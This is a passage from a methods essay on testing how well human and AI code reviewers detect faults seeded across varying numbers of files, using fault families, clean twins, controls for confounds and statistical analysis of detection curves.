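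Language models can write more varied faults, and at least one recent system has a setting for the minimum number of files a fault must change. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a single model both to plant bugs in real codebases and to repair them. Their setting, `min_changed_files`, rejects any bug that changes too few files. A minimum seems necessary, because the model settled into superficial one-line changes when it was simply told to plant a bug. The researchers got more complex bugs by telling it to remove code or undo changes from the project's history, while keeping the program able to run.

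With this setting, a run with a minimum of one file and a run with a minimum of five produce different bugs, not versions of one fault. The five files may also be next to each other or far apart. Wei and colleagues also turn the model's failed repairs into new bugs, and the spread of each new bug depends on what the failed repair changed.

Other generators give less control over spread. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) has coding agents add a feature to a codebase and uses the bugs that arise when the agents unintentionally break existing tests. This is closer to how programmers introduce bugs, but nobody plans where the bugs will be, so an experimenter has to measure their spread afterwards. Wei and colleagues say that BugPilot and a similar generator, SWE-smith, often rely on existing test suites. This reliance matters little here because a fault family needs a test anyway.

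De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, compared two language models with a rule-based tool for planting faults in OpenStack, a cloud platform. Each of their 122 faults was confined to one function. Their checks showed that the models' code was valid Python and compatible with the platform, but not that the model had made exactly one change in meaning. An experimenter can still use a model to propose faults, then choose one and build its dispersion levels by moving functions or adding relays.

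### Clean twins

Each level also needs a clean twin, with edits of the same size in the same places but no fault. For the refund fault, the twin deletes the same two lines from `order_total` and adds these two to `parse_amount`:

```python
    if not text.startswith("USD"):
        return dollars * 100, "cents"
```

No record is ever in dollars, so every refund is still correct after the deletion. A reviewer would be right to call the new branch redundant, but reporting a wrong refund would be a false alarm.

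At levels 4 and 5, the file containing `order_total` is identical in the faulty shop and the twin, so reviewers who see only that file and `jobs.py` should flag both about equally often.

The two half-faulty versions, with only part 1 or only part 2, correspond to Juliet's two kinds of corrected code and are a more demanding control than the clean twin. A reviewer who objects to any mention of whole dollars would pass the clean twin but raise a false alarm on the version with only part 1. In NSA's *Sticking to the Facts* (2011), a tool earns a *discrimination* on a test case only if it reports the flaw and flags none of the corrected code.

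A twin can also be too easy to recognise. Much of Juliet's corrected code removes the bug by replacing outside input with a fixed value, which Black (2018), in *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*, lists among the suite's known problems. In the library example, the corrected version hard-codes the library's full path, and a reviewer who notices this can dismiss the case without following the data any further. The refund twin still reads its amounts from outside, so a reviewer can't dismiss it this way.

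### Acceptance checks

Every version should pass five checks before any reviewer sees it.

| Check | What a failed check looks like in the shop |
|---|---|
| The same test fails in the same way | One version crashes instead of paying $0.40 |
| Undoing any one part removes the failure | The refund is still wrong after the conversion is back |
| Measured distances match the intended ones | The amount never passes through a new relay |
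| The clean twin works | The twin also pays $0.40 |
| Added code does not identify the seed | False alarms on twins increase with each relay |

The fault should cause the same failure at every level. At level 5, `save_order` and `load_order` are in different files but must share one `orders` dictionary. If each file creates its own, `load_order` finds no record and the program crashes. The test is meant to fail, but because of the seeded fault rather than a crash. The experimenter should compare the actual payout with the expected one and confirm that the correct version of each level passes.

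Juliet shows how easily such errors survive. Black reports 104 buffer overflow cases in version 1.2 that needed repair because they caused no overflow. In one group, each program measured a string wrongly and reserved too little memory, as intended, but then used the same wrong length when copying, so the copy always fitted. Another 5,200 cases of a different flaw did not work as intended on Unix systems.

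In 24 more cases, spreading the code had changed the fault to one the case was not meant to test. A function reserved temporary memory and returned it to its caller, but that memory is no longer valid once the function ends. NIST found no repair that preserved the purpose of these cases, so it removed them.

Model-written faults also don't always cause a visible failure. Of the 79 that De Rosa and colleagues ran, 77 were in code that the test workload executed, but only 44 caused a failure that any of their checks detected. The other 33 executed faults may have been harmless changes, or faults that the platform tolerated or the workload didn't expose. In *Diff-Based Code Corruption Using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026) automatically discarded any generated program that passed all its tests, along with duplicates and programs that Python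 could not parse. That filter removes harmless changes, but an experimenter with a fault family also needs each version to produce the specific wrong result.

Wei and colleagues use a check they call *inverse mutation testing* to confirm that every changed file is necessary to the bug. Starting with the complete bug, they restore one changed file, run the tests, and put the faulty file back before trying the next. A file counts as necessary if restoring it makes at least one failing test pass. If any file is unnecessary, they reject the bug.

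Two changes adapt this rule to a fault family. First, the experimenter should restore parts instead of files. At level 1, both parts of the refund fault are in the same file, so restoring the file removes both and can't show whether each is necessary. Second, restoring any single part should make the family's one chosen test pass. Under the original rule, three unrelated bugs in three files would all count as necessary, because repairing each would fix its own test. With one test that fails if any of the three bugs is present, repairing a single bug would not make the test pass, so the set would correctly fail the check.

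If a fault has three or more parts, the experimenter should also test smaller combinations of them, because one part might cause the failure alone but not together with a second part that masks it. A fault with *n* parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, which is 6 for three parts and 30 for five.

The experimenter recalculates every distance on the finished code and traces the triggering input through it. A common mistake would be to add `fetch_order` but leave `order_total` calling `load_order` directly, which would not lengthen the path. Moving a function can also have side effects, such as adding a directory that changes *F* in a family meant to vary only crossings.

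The working twin, the corrected version of the faulty code, has to pass the refund test and have the same measured layout as the faulty version. It should be tested as thoroughly as the faulty code. According to Black, 576 Juliet cases had incorrect guards against numerical overflow, so a tool's correct report of an overflow there could have been counted as a false alarm.

Kratkiewicz and Lippmann checked their overflows with a compiler extension that detects them at run time, or by confirming that the largest version crashed. But they found mistakes in a few cases only after looking at early results from PolySpace, one of the five tools in their study. Such corrections can favour the tool that prompted them, because mistakes that only the other tools would have exposed stay in the collection. It is safer to finish the checks before the reviews start, and to rerun every reviewer if a version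 is repaired later.

The programs should contain no labels or telltale code. Many existing collections have labels that a conventional tool ignores but a language model can read. Juliet puts "bad" and "good" in function names so that a script can score the results, and Kratkiewicz and Lippmann put the comment "BAD" or "OK" just above the relevant line. Szalontai and colleagues found comments such as "Here is the bug" in DebugBench, an earlier set of model-written bugs. Anyone who reuses these programs has to remove the labels and keep the answers in a separate file.

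Repetition can have the same effect as a label. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) notes that LAVA-M, a widely used set of LAVA bugs, and Rode0day, a contest built on the same technique, contain many bugs with similar structure. Each bug in LAVA-M uses the same two functions to store and load an input value, then compares that value with a constant. A reviewer who knows this pattern can find the next bug without understanding the program.

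Relays carry a similar risk, because a function that only calls another may look suspicious. If only the faulty versions had relays, detection could rise with path length for that reason alone. The experimenter should therefore put the same relays in the fault-free twin, so that suspicion of them also shows up as false alarms. If reviewers flag 5 percent of twins without relays and 25 percent of twins with four, reviewers are reacting to the relays. The experimenter should then build the longer paths another way, for instance from existing functions in the codebase.

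### Isolating and removing the seeds

Seeded faults are real defects, so they belong in isolated copies that nobody can merge or deploy. Wei and colleagues work in containers, which separate each copy from the rest of the machine. They also delete the copy's Git history, because the model could otherwise look up the original code. Reviewers also need copies without the history, or they could find the four edited lines of the refund fault with a single command.

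After testing each fault, De Rosa and colleagues restored a fault-free copy of the code so that one fault's changes couldn't affect the next test. A log should record each version's edits, level, measured distances, test results and twin, along with where each copy is and who received it. Once the reviews are finished, the experimenter deletes the copies and compares the real repository's checksum with one taken before the experiment, to confirm that no seeded fault has reached it.

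## Keeping other causes of difficulty constant

Even within a fault family, other things can change along with the spread. A version with more parts usually has more edited lines, and a version in more files gives the reviewer more files to open. Moving an edit may also put it next to code that makes it look strange. Each of these is a possible *confound*, something that varies with the spread and could itself explain a rise or fall in detection.

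### More parts can help or hurt

Suppose a reviewer notices each part of a fault independently with probability *p*, and noticing any one part is enough to find the fault. With *k* parts, the chance of finding it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula as for unrelated faults. With *p* = 0.3, this chance rises from 30 percent for one part to 83 percent for five. This model suits a fault whose parts each look wrong, such as the same missing check in five files.

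If the reviewer has to notice every part and then connect them, the chance of finding the fault is at most *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.8, this limit falls from 80 percent for one part to 33 percent for five. The refund fault is closer to this model because neither of its parts is wrong by itself.

Many reviews probably fall between the two. A reviewer might notice one strange line and then search for whatever it affects. The last column of the table assumes that a reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing each part and, after noticing one, a 70 percent chance of tracing each of the others.

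| Parts | Any part is enough (*p* = 0.3) | All parts needed (*p* = 0.8) | Notice one, trace the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 66% | 51% | 32% |
| 4 | 76% | 41% | 26% |
| 5 | 83% | 33% | 20% |

In the last column, detection rises and then falls, so an experimenter who tested only one part and three parts would conclude that the number of parts hardly affects detection.

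Independence is a doubtful assumption. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on files with one, three, five or nine separate vulnerabilities. In C files with three, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B found 55 percent of the vulnerabilities. If its successes had been independent, it would have found all three in about 16 percent of the files, but its list was exactly right in 23 percent. With five per file, the expected figure under independence was 1.7 percent and the actual figure was 8.4 percent. The successes evidently cluster, perhaps because some files are easier than others. Clustering among the parts of a fault would raise the chance of noticing all of them above *p*ᵏ and lower the chance of noticing at least one.

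In the same results, the share of vulnerabilities that the model found fell from 91 percent with one per file to 39 percent with nine. *MultiVulnBench*, a collection of 20,000 files in four languages, shows the same pattern. Several seeded faults in one copy of the code could therefore interfere with one another, particularly at compact levels where they share a file. An experimenter should put one seeded fault in each copy and keep its number of parts fixed, unless the experiment is about that number.

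### How odd each part looks alone

The right model depends on how likely a reviewer is to notice each part without the others, so the experimenter should measure this before the main run. For the refund fault, the experimenter gives one group of reviewers the version with only part 1, a second group the version with only part 2, and a third group the correct code, then records how often each group flags the edited places. None of these reviewers should take part in the main experiment.

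These ratings give a baseline for the full fault. If reviewers flag part 1 in 20 percent of readings and part 2 in 10 percent, they should flag at least one of the two in about 28 percent of readings even if nobody connects them. A flag rate near 28 percent for the full fault would be no evidence that reviewers understood how the parts combine.

The surrounding code also affects how noticeable each part is. A line that returns whole dollars may stand out more in a file where every other function uses cents, so each part needs a rating in the file arrangement of each level. The ratings should be equal across levels but need not be low. Small pilots can miss sizeable differences. If the true flag rate were 14 percent, 20 readings would still produce no flags about 5 percent of the time.

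Names should also stay the same across levels. *SoK* (2025) reports that renaming things in a function, without changing its behaviour, was enough to change language models' verdicts on whether it was vulnerable.

### Edited lines and the amount of code

The five levels of the refund fault have identical edits, so the number of edited lines cannot explain a difference between them. Edit size is harder to control when the number of parts varies. Six edited lines could form one part of six lines, two parts of three, or three parts of two, but then each part gets smaller as the fault spreads. If every part has two lines, the total grows instead. An experimenter can't hold both part size and total constant, but can build one family of each kind and check whether the results agree.

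Longer changes attract more attention. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analysed review comments on pull requests from popular Java projects on GitHub. In their statistical model, each added line raised the odds that a file received any comment by about 0.7 percent, so 100 more lines would roughly double them. A comment is only a rough sign of attention and may have nothing to do with a fault.

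Reviewers also pay less attention to each file when there are more files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) studied pull requests from 182 projects in *Does Order Matter?* and found that each additional file lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 8.7 percent. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60 percent. For language models, the evidence on extra code is mixed. In Lira and colleagues' results for C code, only three of twelve comparisons between amounts of context were statistically significant. All three favoured less context, but the test included no safe functions, so it could not reveal false alarms.

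Reviews should contain the same number of files and tokens at every level. Leaving `jobs.py` aside, a ten-file review would contain one file from the refund path and nine unrelated files at level 1, and five of each at level 5. The unrelated files should come from the same pool at every level.

The experimenter also has to confirm that the reviewer received all of this code. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) examined 15 papers on vulnerability detection and found that eight used at least one model limited to 512 tokens of input. Many of the vulnerable functions were longer, so the model may never have received the faulty lines. Current models accept far more text, but a tool can still shorten its input or skip files. This would affect dispersed faults more, because a fault spread over five files is more likely to have a part missing than a fault in a single file.

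### The order of files

GitHub and similar tools list changed files alphabetically, so a file's name affects when a reviewer reaches it. Fregnan and colleagues measured the consequences in an online experiment with 106 participants, most of them software developers. Each participant reviewed a change to five Java files of 44 to 63 lines. The researchers had seeded two unrelated defects in two of the files and didn't mention them to the participants:

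- **Corner case:** the documentation promises a 10 percent discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but the condition in the code leaves out level 2.
- **Missing break:** in a list of shipping rates by country, the entry for the UK lacks the `break` statement that should end it, so the program also applies the default rate.

For 56 participants, the corner case was in the first file and the missing break in the last. For the other 50, the researchers swapped the two files by renaming them. The defective files were almost equally long and neither called the other.

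| Defect | Found in first file | Found in last file | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 0.011 |
| Missing break | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 0.346 |

The odds of finding the corner case (the number who found it divided by the number who didn't) were 64 percent lower when it was in the last file than when it was in the first. Rahman and colleagues cite this result as showing that a defect in the first file is 64 percent "more likely" to be found, which confuses odds with probability. Calculated from the counts, the probability was 69 percent higher for the first file. Participants also kept the first file on screen longer, for 8.6 minutes on average compared with 6.1 for the last.

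Both defects were found more often when they were in the first file, though the effect looked weaker for the missing break. Fregnan and colleagues suggest this is because a reviewer can recognise a missing break as a familiar pattern, while the corner case requires comparing the code with its documentation. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. A rough comparison of the two effects gives a *p*-value of about 0.25, so chance could easily explain the difference.

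An experimenter could easily mistake a drop of 25 percentage points caused by order alone for an effect of dispersion. Spreading a fault also changes the positions it occupies. If *k* of *n* files contain part of the fault and the order is random, the first file contains a part with probability *k*/*n*, and so does the last. In a ten-file review, that is 10 percent for a fault in one file and 50 percent for a fault in five. A part in the first file makes the fault easier to detect if noticing any part is enough, while a part in the last file makes it harder to detect if the reviewer needs to notice them all.

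Data from real projects suggest the same effect but are harder to interpret. In the comment model by Fregnan and colleagues, moving a file from the start of the file list to the end lowered its odds of receiving a comment by about 29 percent, roughly as much as removing 50 added lines. Shape of Code's *Impact of number of files on number of review comments* (2022), an analysis of the same data, estimates that the number of comments falls by around 16 percent with each successive file.

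Rahman and colleagues examined whether a file's position in a pull request was related to later bug fixes. Among files that developers changed again in a later pull request, the next change was a bug fix for 56.7 percent of those listed first and 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth. This is weak evidence for an effect of order, because only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes position with pull request size. It is also weak because the researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "error" in commit messages.

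Order can matter even more to language models. In *Order Matters!*, Rafi, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat a failing test and a list of the methods it runs, and asked for the ten most suspicious methods. Across 501 Java bugs, the model's first choice was correct 57 percent of the time when the faulty method came first in the list, and 20 percent when the list was reversed. Both models are now old. Asking for a ranking may also lead a model to copy the input order, so the effect could be smaller in an ordinary review.

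Shorter lists nearly removed the effect of order. When Rafi and colleagues divided the Java methods into groups of 50, the results for the two orders differed by 22 percentage points, but with groups of 10 the difference was only 1 point. This could distort the decomposition gap, because reviewing the whole codebase involves a long list of files, while reviewing it in pieces involves short ones. If order lowers detection only in the long list, the gap will understate how much information dividing the codebase removes.

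It is better to draw a random file order for each review, and use the same order for the faulty version and its clean twin, than to use one fixed order throughout. A fixed order doesn't solve the problem, because the relevant code is in different files at each level. As long as the total number of files stays the same, random orders also give any two files the same average separation at every level, (*n* + 1)/3 positions, or about 3.7 with ten files.

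However, reviewers may not follow the displayed order. Rahman and colleagues cite a figure of 44.6 percent for reviewers who depart from alphabetical order, and *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) looked for the orders they use instead, such as starting with the largest change. The experimenter should therefore record which files a reviewer opens and when.

### Fault class in VulnBench 2.0

Comparisons between different faults are especially vulnerable to confounds, because local and dispersed faults may be of different kinds. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Its benchmark, VulnBench 2.0, comes from the security company Snyk and contains 108 vulnerabilities in 20 open-source web applications. In 62 of them, the path from the source (here, an attacker's input) to the sink crosses files. In each of the other 46,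 the path stays within one file. Nine combinations of tool and model reviewed each application once, without hints.

One of these was Claude Code's built-in security review command, running Anthropic's Opus 5. It found 53 of the 62 cross-file vulnerabilities (85 percent) and 32 of the 46 same-file ones (70 percent), as if spreading a vulnerability over several files made it easier to find.

The command's instructions suggest another explanation. They exclude one class of vulnerability and restrict two others to cases where the model is extremely confident:

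- **Regular-expression denial of service** (excluded): certain inputs make a text search run for so long that the program stops responding.
- **Prototype pollution** (restricted): an attacker's input changes properties that many objects in a JavaScript program share.
- **Open redirect** (restricted): a website forwards visitors to an address that an attacker chose.

Claude Code missed 11 of the 20 vulnerabilities in these three classes. Those 11 include eight of its 14 same-file misses but only three of its nine cross-file misses. Outside these classes, it missed six vulnerabilities within a file and six across files. Its miss rate for these remaining vulnerabilities is 16 to 21 percent within a file and 10 to 12 percent across files, depending on how the 20 excluded vulnerabilities divide between the two groups. Excluding the three classes removes much of the apparent benefit of spread,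 though perhaps not all of it.

To test the effect of the instructions, Tal and colleagues ran Opus 5 again with a general request to audit the code instead of the security review command. On the 19 applications that this run completed, Opus 5 found 16 of the 20 vulnerabilities in the three classes, including all 9 that it had found with the command. In most other classes, it found 71 of 78, compared with 69 before. The result in the three classes met thresholds that the researchers had set before analysing the classes. This is good evidence that the instructions caused many of the misses, although the researchers ran each prompt only once and the runs were about a month apart.

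By contrast, Snyk's own static analyser, Snyk Code, found a smaller share of the cross-file vulnerabilities (49 of 62, or 79 percent) than of the same-file ones (40 of 46, or 87 percent). Most of this difference comes from cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's text runs as code in another user's browser. Without that class, Snyk Code found 85 percent of each (47 of 55 cross-file and 29 of 34 same-file). In five of the seven cross-file cases of cross-site scripting, data also passes from server code into a browser page, and Snyk Code missed all five. The passage from server to browser, rather than the number of files, may have been the obstacle.

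The two groups also differ in programming language. Go accounts for 40 percent of the cross-file vulnerabilities but only 15 percent of the same-file ones, while JavaScript and TypeScript together account for 16 percent of the cross-file vulnerabilities and 43 percent of the same-file ones. DeepSec, another tool in the comparison, selects files by fixed rules before a model reads anything. Its selection included at least one relevant file for all 12 Java vulnerabilities but for only 11 of the 32 in Go. A tool like this could seem poor at finding cross-file vulnerabilities only because its model never receives most of the Go code.

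A fault family avoids these problems, as long as an experiment with several families includes each family at every level. Before the main run, the experimenter should read any built-in review instructions and check that the reviewer reports the chosen class of fault when the fault is in its most compact form.

### Scoring and commercial interest

The scoring rule can also favour one kind of fault. In VulnBench 2.0, a report has to name the right class and give locations within two lines of the correct ones. It must identify both the source and the sink if the reference answer lists three or more locations, but only one of them if the answer lists two. The stricter requirement applies to 61 of the 62 cross-file vulnerabilities but only 29 of the 46 same-file ones. Claude Code still did better on the cross-file group, but for other tools the rule could make spread-out faults seem harder to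 find than they are.

A scanner's score can depend heavily on how close a reported line must be to the fault to count as a match. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's security scanner, Codex Security, found the right file for 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities but came within two lines of only 34. It often pointed to the beginning of the function instead of the dangerous call, typically about six lines too early. Allowing ten lines instead of two would add 37 matches for Codex Security and none for Snyk Code. A developer may need the exact line, but a dispersion experiment mainly needs to measure whether the reviewer understood the fault.

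All the authors work for Snyk, which develops Snyk Code, and one of them is the product's owner. Snyk Code came first in their main comparison, with 89 vulnerabilities to Claude Code's 85, a difference they say could be due to chance. Their choices could have favoured either side. Some of the prompts for planting vulnerabilities included examples from a Snyk database, but OpenAI and Anthropic models helped to plant vulnerabilities that the same companies' models later had to find. The researchers disclose all this and have published their data. They also report that Opus 5 did better than Snyk Code with the general request, finding 93 of the 105 vulnerabilities in the 19 applications to Snyk Code's 87.

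### Checklist

| Confound | Control | Sign that the control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | Keep it fixed, or vary it in a separate family | Detection matches the any-part formula, using the ratings of single parts |
| Lines edited | Use identical edits at every level | False alarms on clean twins rise with the size of the edits |
| Amount of code | Show equal numbers of files and tokens | Logs show shortened input or unopened files |
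| Crowding | Put one seeded fault in each copy | Reviewers stop after a similar number of findings in every copy |
| File order | Draw a random order for each review and reuse it for the twin | At some levels, the faulty files come first or last more often |
| Fault class | Use the same fault at every level | The reviewer misses the fault even in its most compact form |
| Review instructions | Use one general prompt and read any built-in rules | Another prompt reveals a class of fault that was missing from the reports |
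| Programming language | Use one language within each family | A tool skips most files in one language |
| Oddness of each part | Rate each part alone, in the surroundings of each level | Ratings rise or fall with dispersion |
| Scoring rule | Require the same evidence at every level | A looser limit on line numbers changes the shape of the detection curve |

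## Running the reviews and fitting the detection curves

Reviewers examine every fault family at every dispersion level, both with the whole codebase and in separate units. This is a *crossed design*, meaning every level occurs with both kinds of review. Both detection curves come from the same families, so a fault that is hard for everyone lowers both curves and doesn't create a gap between them.

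An experiment with 30 families and five levels needs 300 reviews of faulty code. In half of them the reviewer sees the whole codebase at once, and in the other half the reviewer sees it in units. The clean twins double this to 600 reviews, or 1,800 if a language model does each review three times. The experimenter mixes faulty and clean versions in random order and doesn't tell reviewers how many contain a fault.

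The lowest level is a check. At level 1 of the refund family, the whole dependency path is in one file, so a unit reviewer has everything needed to find the fault. If the two curves differ there, the cause is something other than missing information, such as different instructions.

A person who has seen the refund fault at level 2 may recognise it at level 5, so no person should see two versions of one fault. The clean twin counts as a version because it has the same layout. Each family then has 20 conditions (five levels, two kinds of review, faulty or clean), and each needs a different person. If everyone reviews five codebases, 600 reviews take 120 people. Unit reviews need more people because each unit needs its own reader; someone who reads five units still remembers the first when reading the last. Models are easier to manage because every review can start in a fresh session with no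 memory of the others.

### Equal effort and repeated runs

If five unit reviewers spend an hour each and the whole-codebase reviewer also spends an hour, the units get five times as much review time in total. Extra reviews find extra faults even when the same model does all of them. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested reviewers on 30 code modules, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Separate sessions with the same model agreed on only 52.2 percent of the errors that either session found. Song's main comparison therefore gave each method two reviews. Two reviews by the same model caught 42.7 percent of the errors, while one by that model and one by a different model caught 56.7 percent.

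In a dispersion experiment, a model's effort can be measured in total tokens, including those spent on summaries, and a person's in total minutes, such as an hour for the whole shop or 12 minutes for each of five units. Counting reviews would not work, because five reviews that each cover a fifth of the code involve about as much text as one review of all of it.

Repeated runs show how much a model's results vary by chance, but they are a poor substitute for more families. If two runs on the same version have a correlation of *ρ*, then *r* runs on each of *n* families are worth about

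*nr* / (1 + (*r* − 1)*ρ*)

independent results. With *ρ* = 0.6, three runs on 30 families are worth about 41 results, and no number of runs would be worth more than 50. Song averaged the three runs on each item and compared 30 pairs instead of 90.

The experimenter also needs a rule for scoring failed runs. Song discovered that 14 sessions had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, and that the original scoring had treated them as reviews with no findings. Eight of the 14 were in the same condition, out of ten. Song excluded the failed sessions and also reported the results with failures scored as zero. In a dispersion experiment, a model is more likely to time out when reviewing the whole codebase than when reviewing a single unit. Excluding those failures would make whole-codebase review look better than it is, so the experimenter should count them as misses and also report the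 results with them excluded.

### Credit for naming the mechanism

A reviewer can reject faulty code for the wrong reason. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, measured how often this happens when AI tools review pull requests for security. In one case, a pull request let users of one project reach saved data from another. CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, blocked the request but cited how the web page displayed secrets, so a programmer who fixed only that would have left the saved data exposed.

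Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit with their own tool, PRGuard, on 31 vulnerable pull requests. They took 19 from project histories, and the other 12 contained vulnerabilities that PRGuard had found earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the comparison, PRGuard ran a DeepSeek model.

| Pull requests | Tool | Blocked | Named the vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 from project histories | CodeRabbit | 14 | 12 |
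| 19 from project histories | PRGuard | 12 | 12 |
| 12 discovered by PRGuard | CodeRabbit | 10 | 4 |
| 12 discovered by PRGuard | PRGuard | 10 | 10 |

Counting blocked requests would credit CodeRabbit with 24 detections when it made only 16. The paper reports that PRGuard named 1.38 times as many vulnerabilities, but this advantage comes entirely from the 12 that PRGuard had discovered. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the selection bias for GPT-5.5 and treat the DeepSeek run as independent. But both runs used the same review procedure, so DeepSeek may have benefited from the selection too. The comparison is weak evidence that PRGuard is the better tool, though it shows that verdicts can be misleading.

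Verdicts can be especially misleading about dispersed faults. CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 vulnerabilities that a reviewer could establish from the files in the pull request, and none of the seven that required other files. In a smaller test, Chen and colleagues gave a Codex agent free access to the repository and ran it twice on each of seven pull requests. When the evidence was in the changed files, as it was for four pull requests, the agent blocked them in six of eight runs and named three of the four vulnerabilities. For the other three, the evidence was in similar code elsewhere that had no call or import link to the change. The agent blocked these in four of six runs but named none of the vulnerabilities. In this tiny, hand-picked sample, a detection curve based on verdicts would be nearly flat, while one based on diagnoses would fall from 75 percent to zero.

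Chen and colleagues give separate scores for the verdict, for naming the vulnerability, and for supporting the diagnosis with the right code. The refund fault could produce reports like these:

| Report | Rejects the code | Names the mechanism | Supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of payouts is never emptied | Yes | No | No |
| Currency handling looks inconsistent | Yes | No | No |
| Refunds are too small if any record is in dollars | Yes | Yes | No |
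| `parse_amount` stores a plain "40" as dollars and `order_total` returns it as cents | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The detection curve should count only reports that name the mechanism, with the third score reported separately. The third report is the best that someone reviewing only `shop/money` could write, but it is equally true of the clean twin. If it earns credit for the faulty shop, the same report on the twin must count as a false alarm. Reports shouldn't need exact line numbers to earn credit, since a two-line limit in VulnBench 2.0 excluded many reports that pointed to the right file.

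The experimenter writes down the acceptable descriptions before the reviews begin. Chen and colleagues froze such a rubric for every case and had a rule that if they changed a rubric, they would regrade every affected review. Two language models graded each report without knowing which tool had written it. Two people then settled the models' disagreements together and checked some of their agreements. Because the two people worked together, nobody can calculate how often independent human graders would have agreed. It is better for people to grade a sample separately first.

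Diagnoses also varied less between runs than verdicts did. Chen and colleagues ran PRGuard with DeepSeek twice on 44 pull requests. The verdict changed for 11 pull requests, while whether the review named the vulnerability changed for three.

### False alarms

Suppose whole-codebase reviewers find 80 percent of the faults and flag 20 percent of the clean twins, while unit reviewers find 60 percent and flag 5 percent. The hit rates alone can't show which method better distinguishes faulty code from clean code.

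One measure that combines the two rates is *d′* (d-prime):

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.8) = 0.84. An older alternative corrects the hit rate for guessing. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold*, a study of vision in mice, compares the two approaches and gives the correction as

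corrected hit rate = 1 − (1 − hit rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

| Review | Hits | False alarms | *d′* | Corrected hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole codebase | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 75% |
| In units | 60% | 5% | 1.90 | 58% |

A different method scores best on each measure. *d′* assumes that reviewers feel varying degrees of suspicion and report anything above some cutoff, while the correction assumes that they either detect the fault or guess at random. The data can't show which assumption is right because they include only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each method.

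A fixed *false-alarm budget* avoids the choice. Reviewers attach a confidence from 0 to 100 to each report. In a pilot, the experimenter finds a cutoff for each kind of review at which it flags 10 percent of clean twins, then counts only reports above that cutoff in the main experiment. The budget has to apply to the whole codebase, because if five unit reviewers each raise a false alarm 2 percent of the time, independently, about 10 percent of the clean codebases will get at least one.

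If reviewers can't give usable confidence ratings, the experimenter can use *d′* instead. It becomes infinite when a group raises no false alarms, which can easily happen with 30 twins. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The experimenter should also report false alarms at each level, because reviewers may grow more suspicious as the edits spread.

### The point where the curves part

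Suppose 30 invented families produce the following results, with one run per version, equal effort and the same false-alarm budget. The gap and its interval are in percentage points.

| Level | Found whole | Found in units | Gap | Found only whole | Found only in units | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −9 to 9 |
| 2 | 26 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −8 to 15 |
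| 3 | 25 | 21 | 13 | 5 | 1 | −2 to 29 |
| 4 | 24 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 11 to 49 |
| 5 | 22 | 9 | 43 | 14 | 1 | 23 to 63 |

Between levels 1 and 5, detection drops by 60 points when the codebase is reviewed in units and by 17 points when it is reviewed whole. The division into units therefore accounts for only the 43-point difference, the decomposition gap.

The interval for the gap depends on the families that only one kind of review found. If *b* families were found only with the whole codebase and *c* only in units, out of *n*, then

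gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap. At level 3, *b* = 5 and *c* = 1. The gap is 4/30, or 13 points, and the standard error is 7.8 points, so the interval runs from −2 to 29.

The experimenter chooses a margin in advance, equal to the largest loss that would be acceptable in practice. The *failure point* is the lowest tested level at which the whole interval lies above that margin. With a margin of 10 points, the failure point is level 4. Level 3 might also have a gap above 10 points, but the data can't establish that it has any gap.

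Checking five levels makes a false result more likely than checking one. If the gap is expected to grow with dispersion, the experimenter can start at level 5 and work down, stopping at the first level that doesn't clear the margin. In the example, levels 5 and 4 clear it and level 3 does not, so the answer is the same.

Level 4 only narrowly clears the margin. The formula is rough when few families differ, and it would give an interval of zero width if none did. A score-based interval, which usually works better for small samples, runs from about 9 to 47 at level 4 and just misses the margin. The experimenter therefore has to choose the method before seeing the results, and the report should describe the failure point as level 4 or slightly above.

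### How many families

The number of families needed to show that a gap differs from zero is approximately

*n* = (1.96√*s* + 0.84√(*s* − *d*²))² / *d*²

where *d* is the true gap and *s* is the share of families that only one kind of review finds. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, which is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. With the values from level 3, *d* = 0.133 and *s* = 0.2, the answer is about 86 families, nearly three times as many as in the example.

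Showing that the gap at level 3 is above the 10-point margin would take far more families, almost 1,300, because the observed gap of 13.3 points is close to the margin. Even at level 4, where the observed gap is 30 points, another experiment with 30 families would show that the gap is above the margin only about 55 percent of the time. Using about 55 families would raise that to 80 percent. These figures assume that the observed gaps are the true ones. Someone planning a study would take *d* and *s* from a pilot and try several values of each.

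### Fitting the curves

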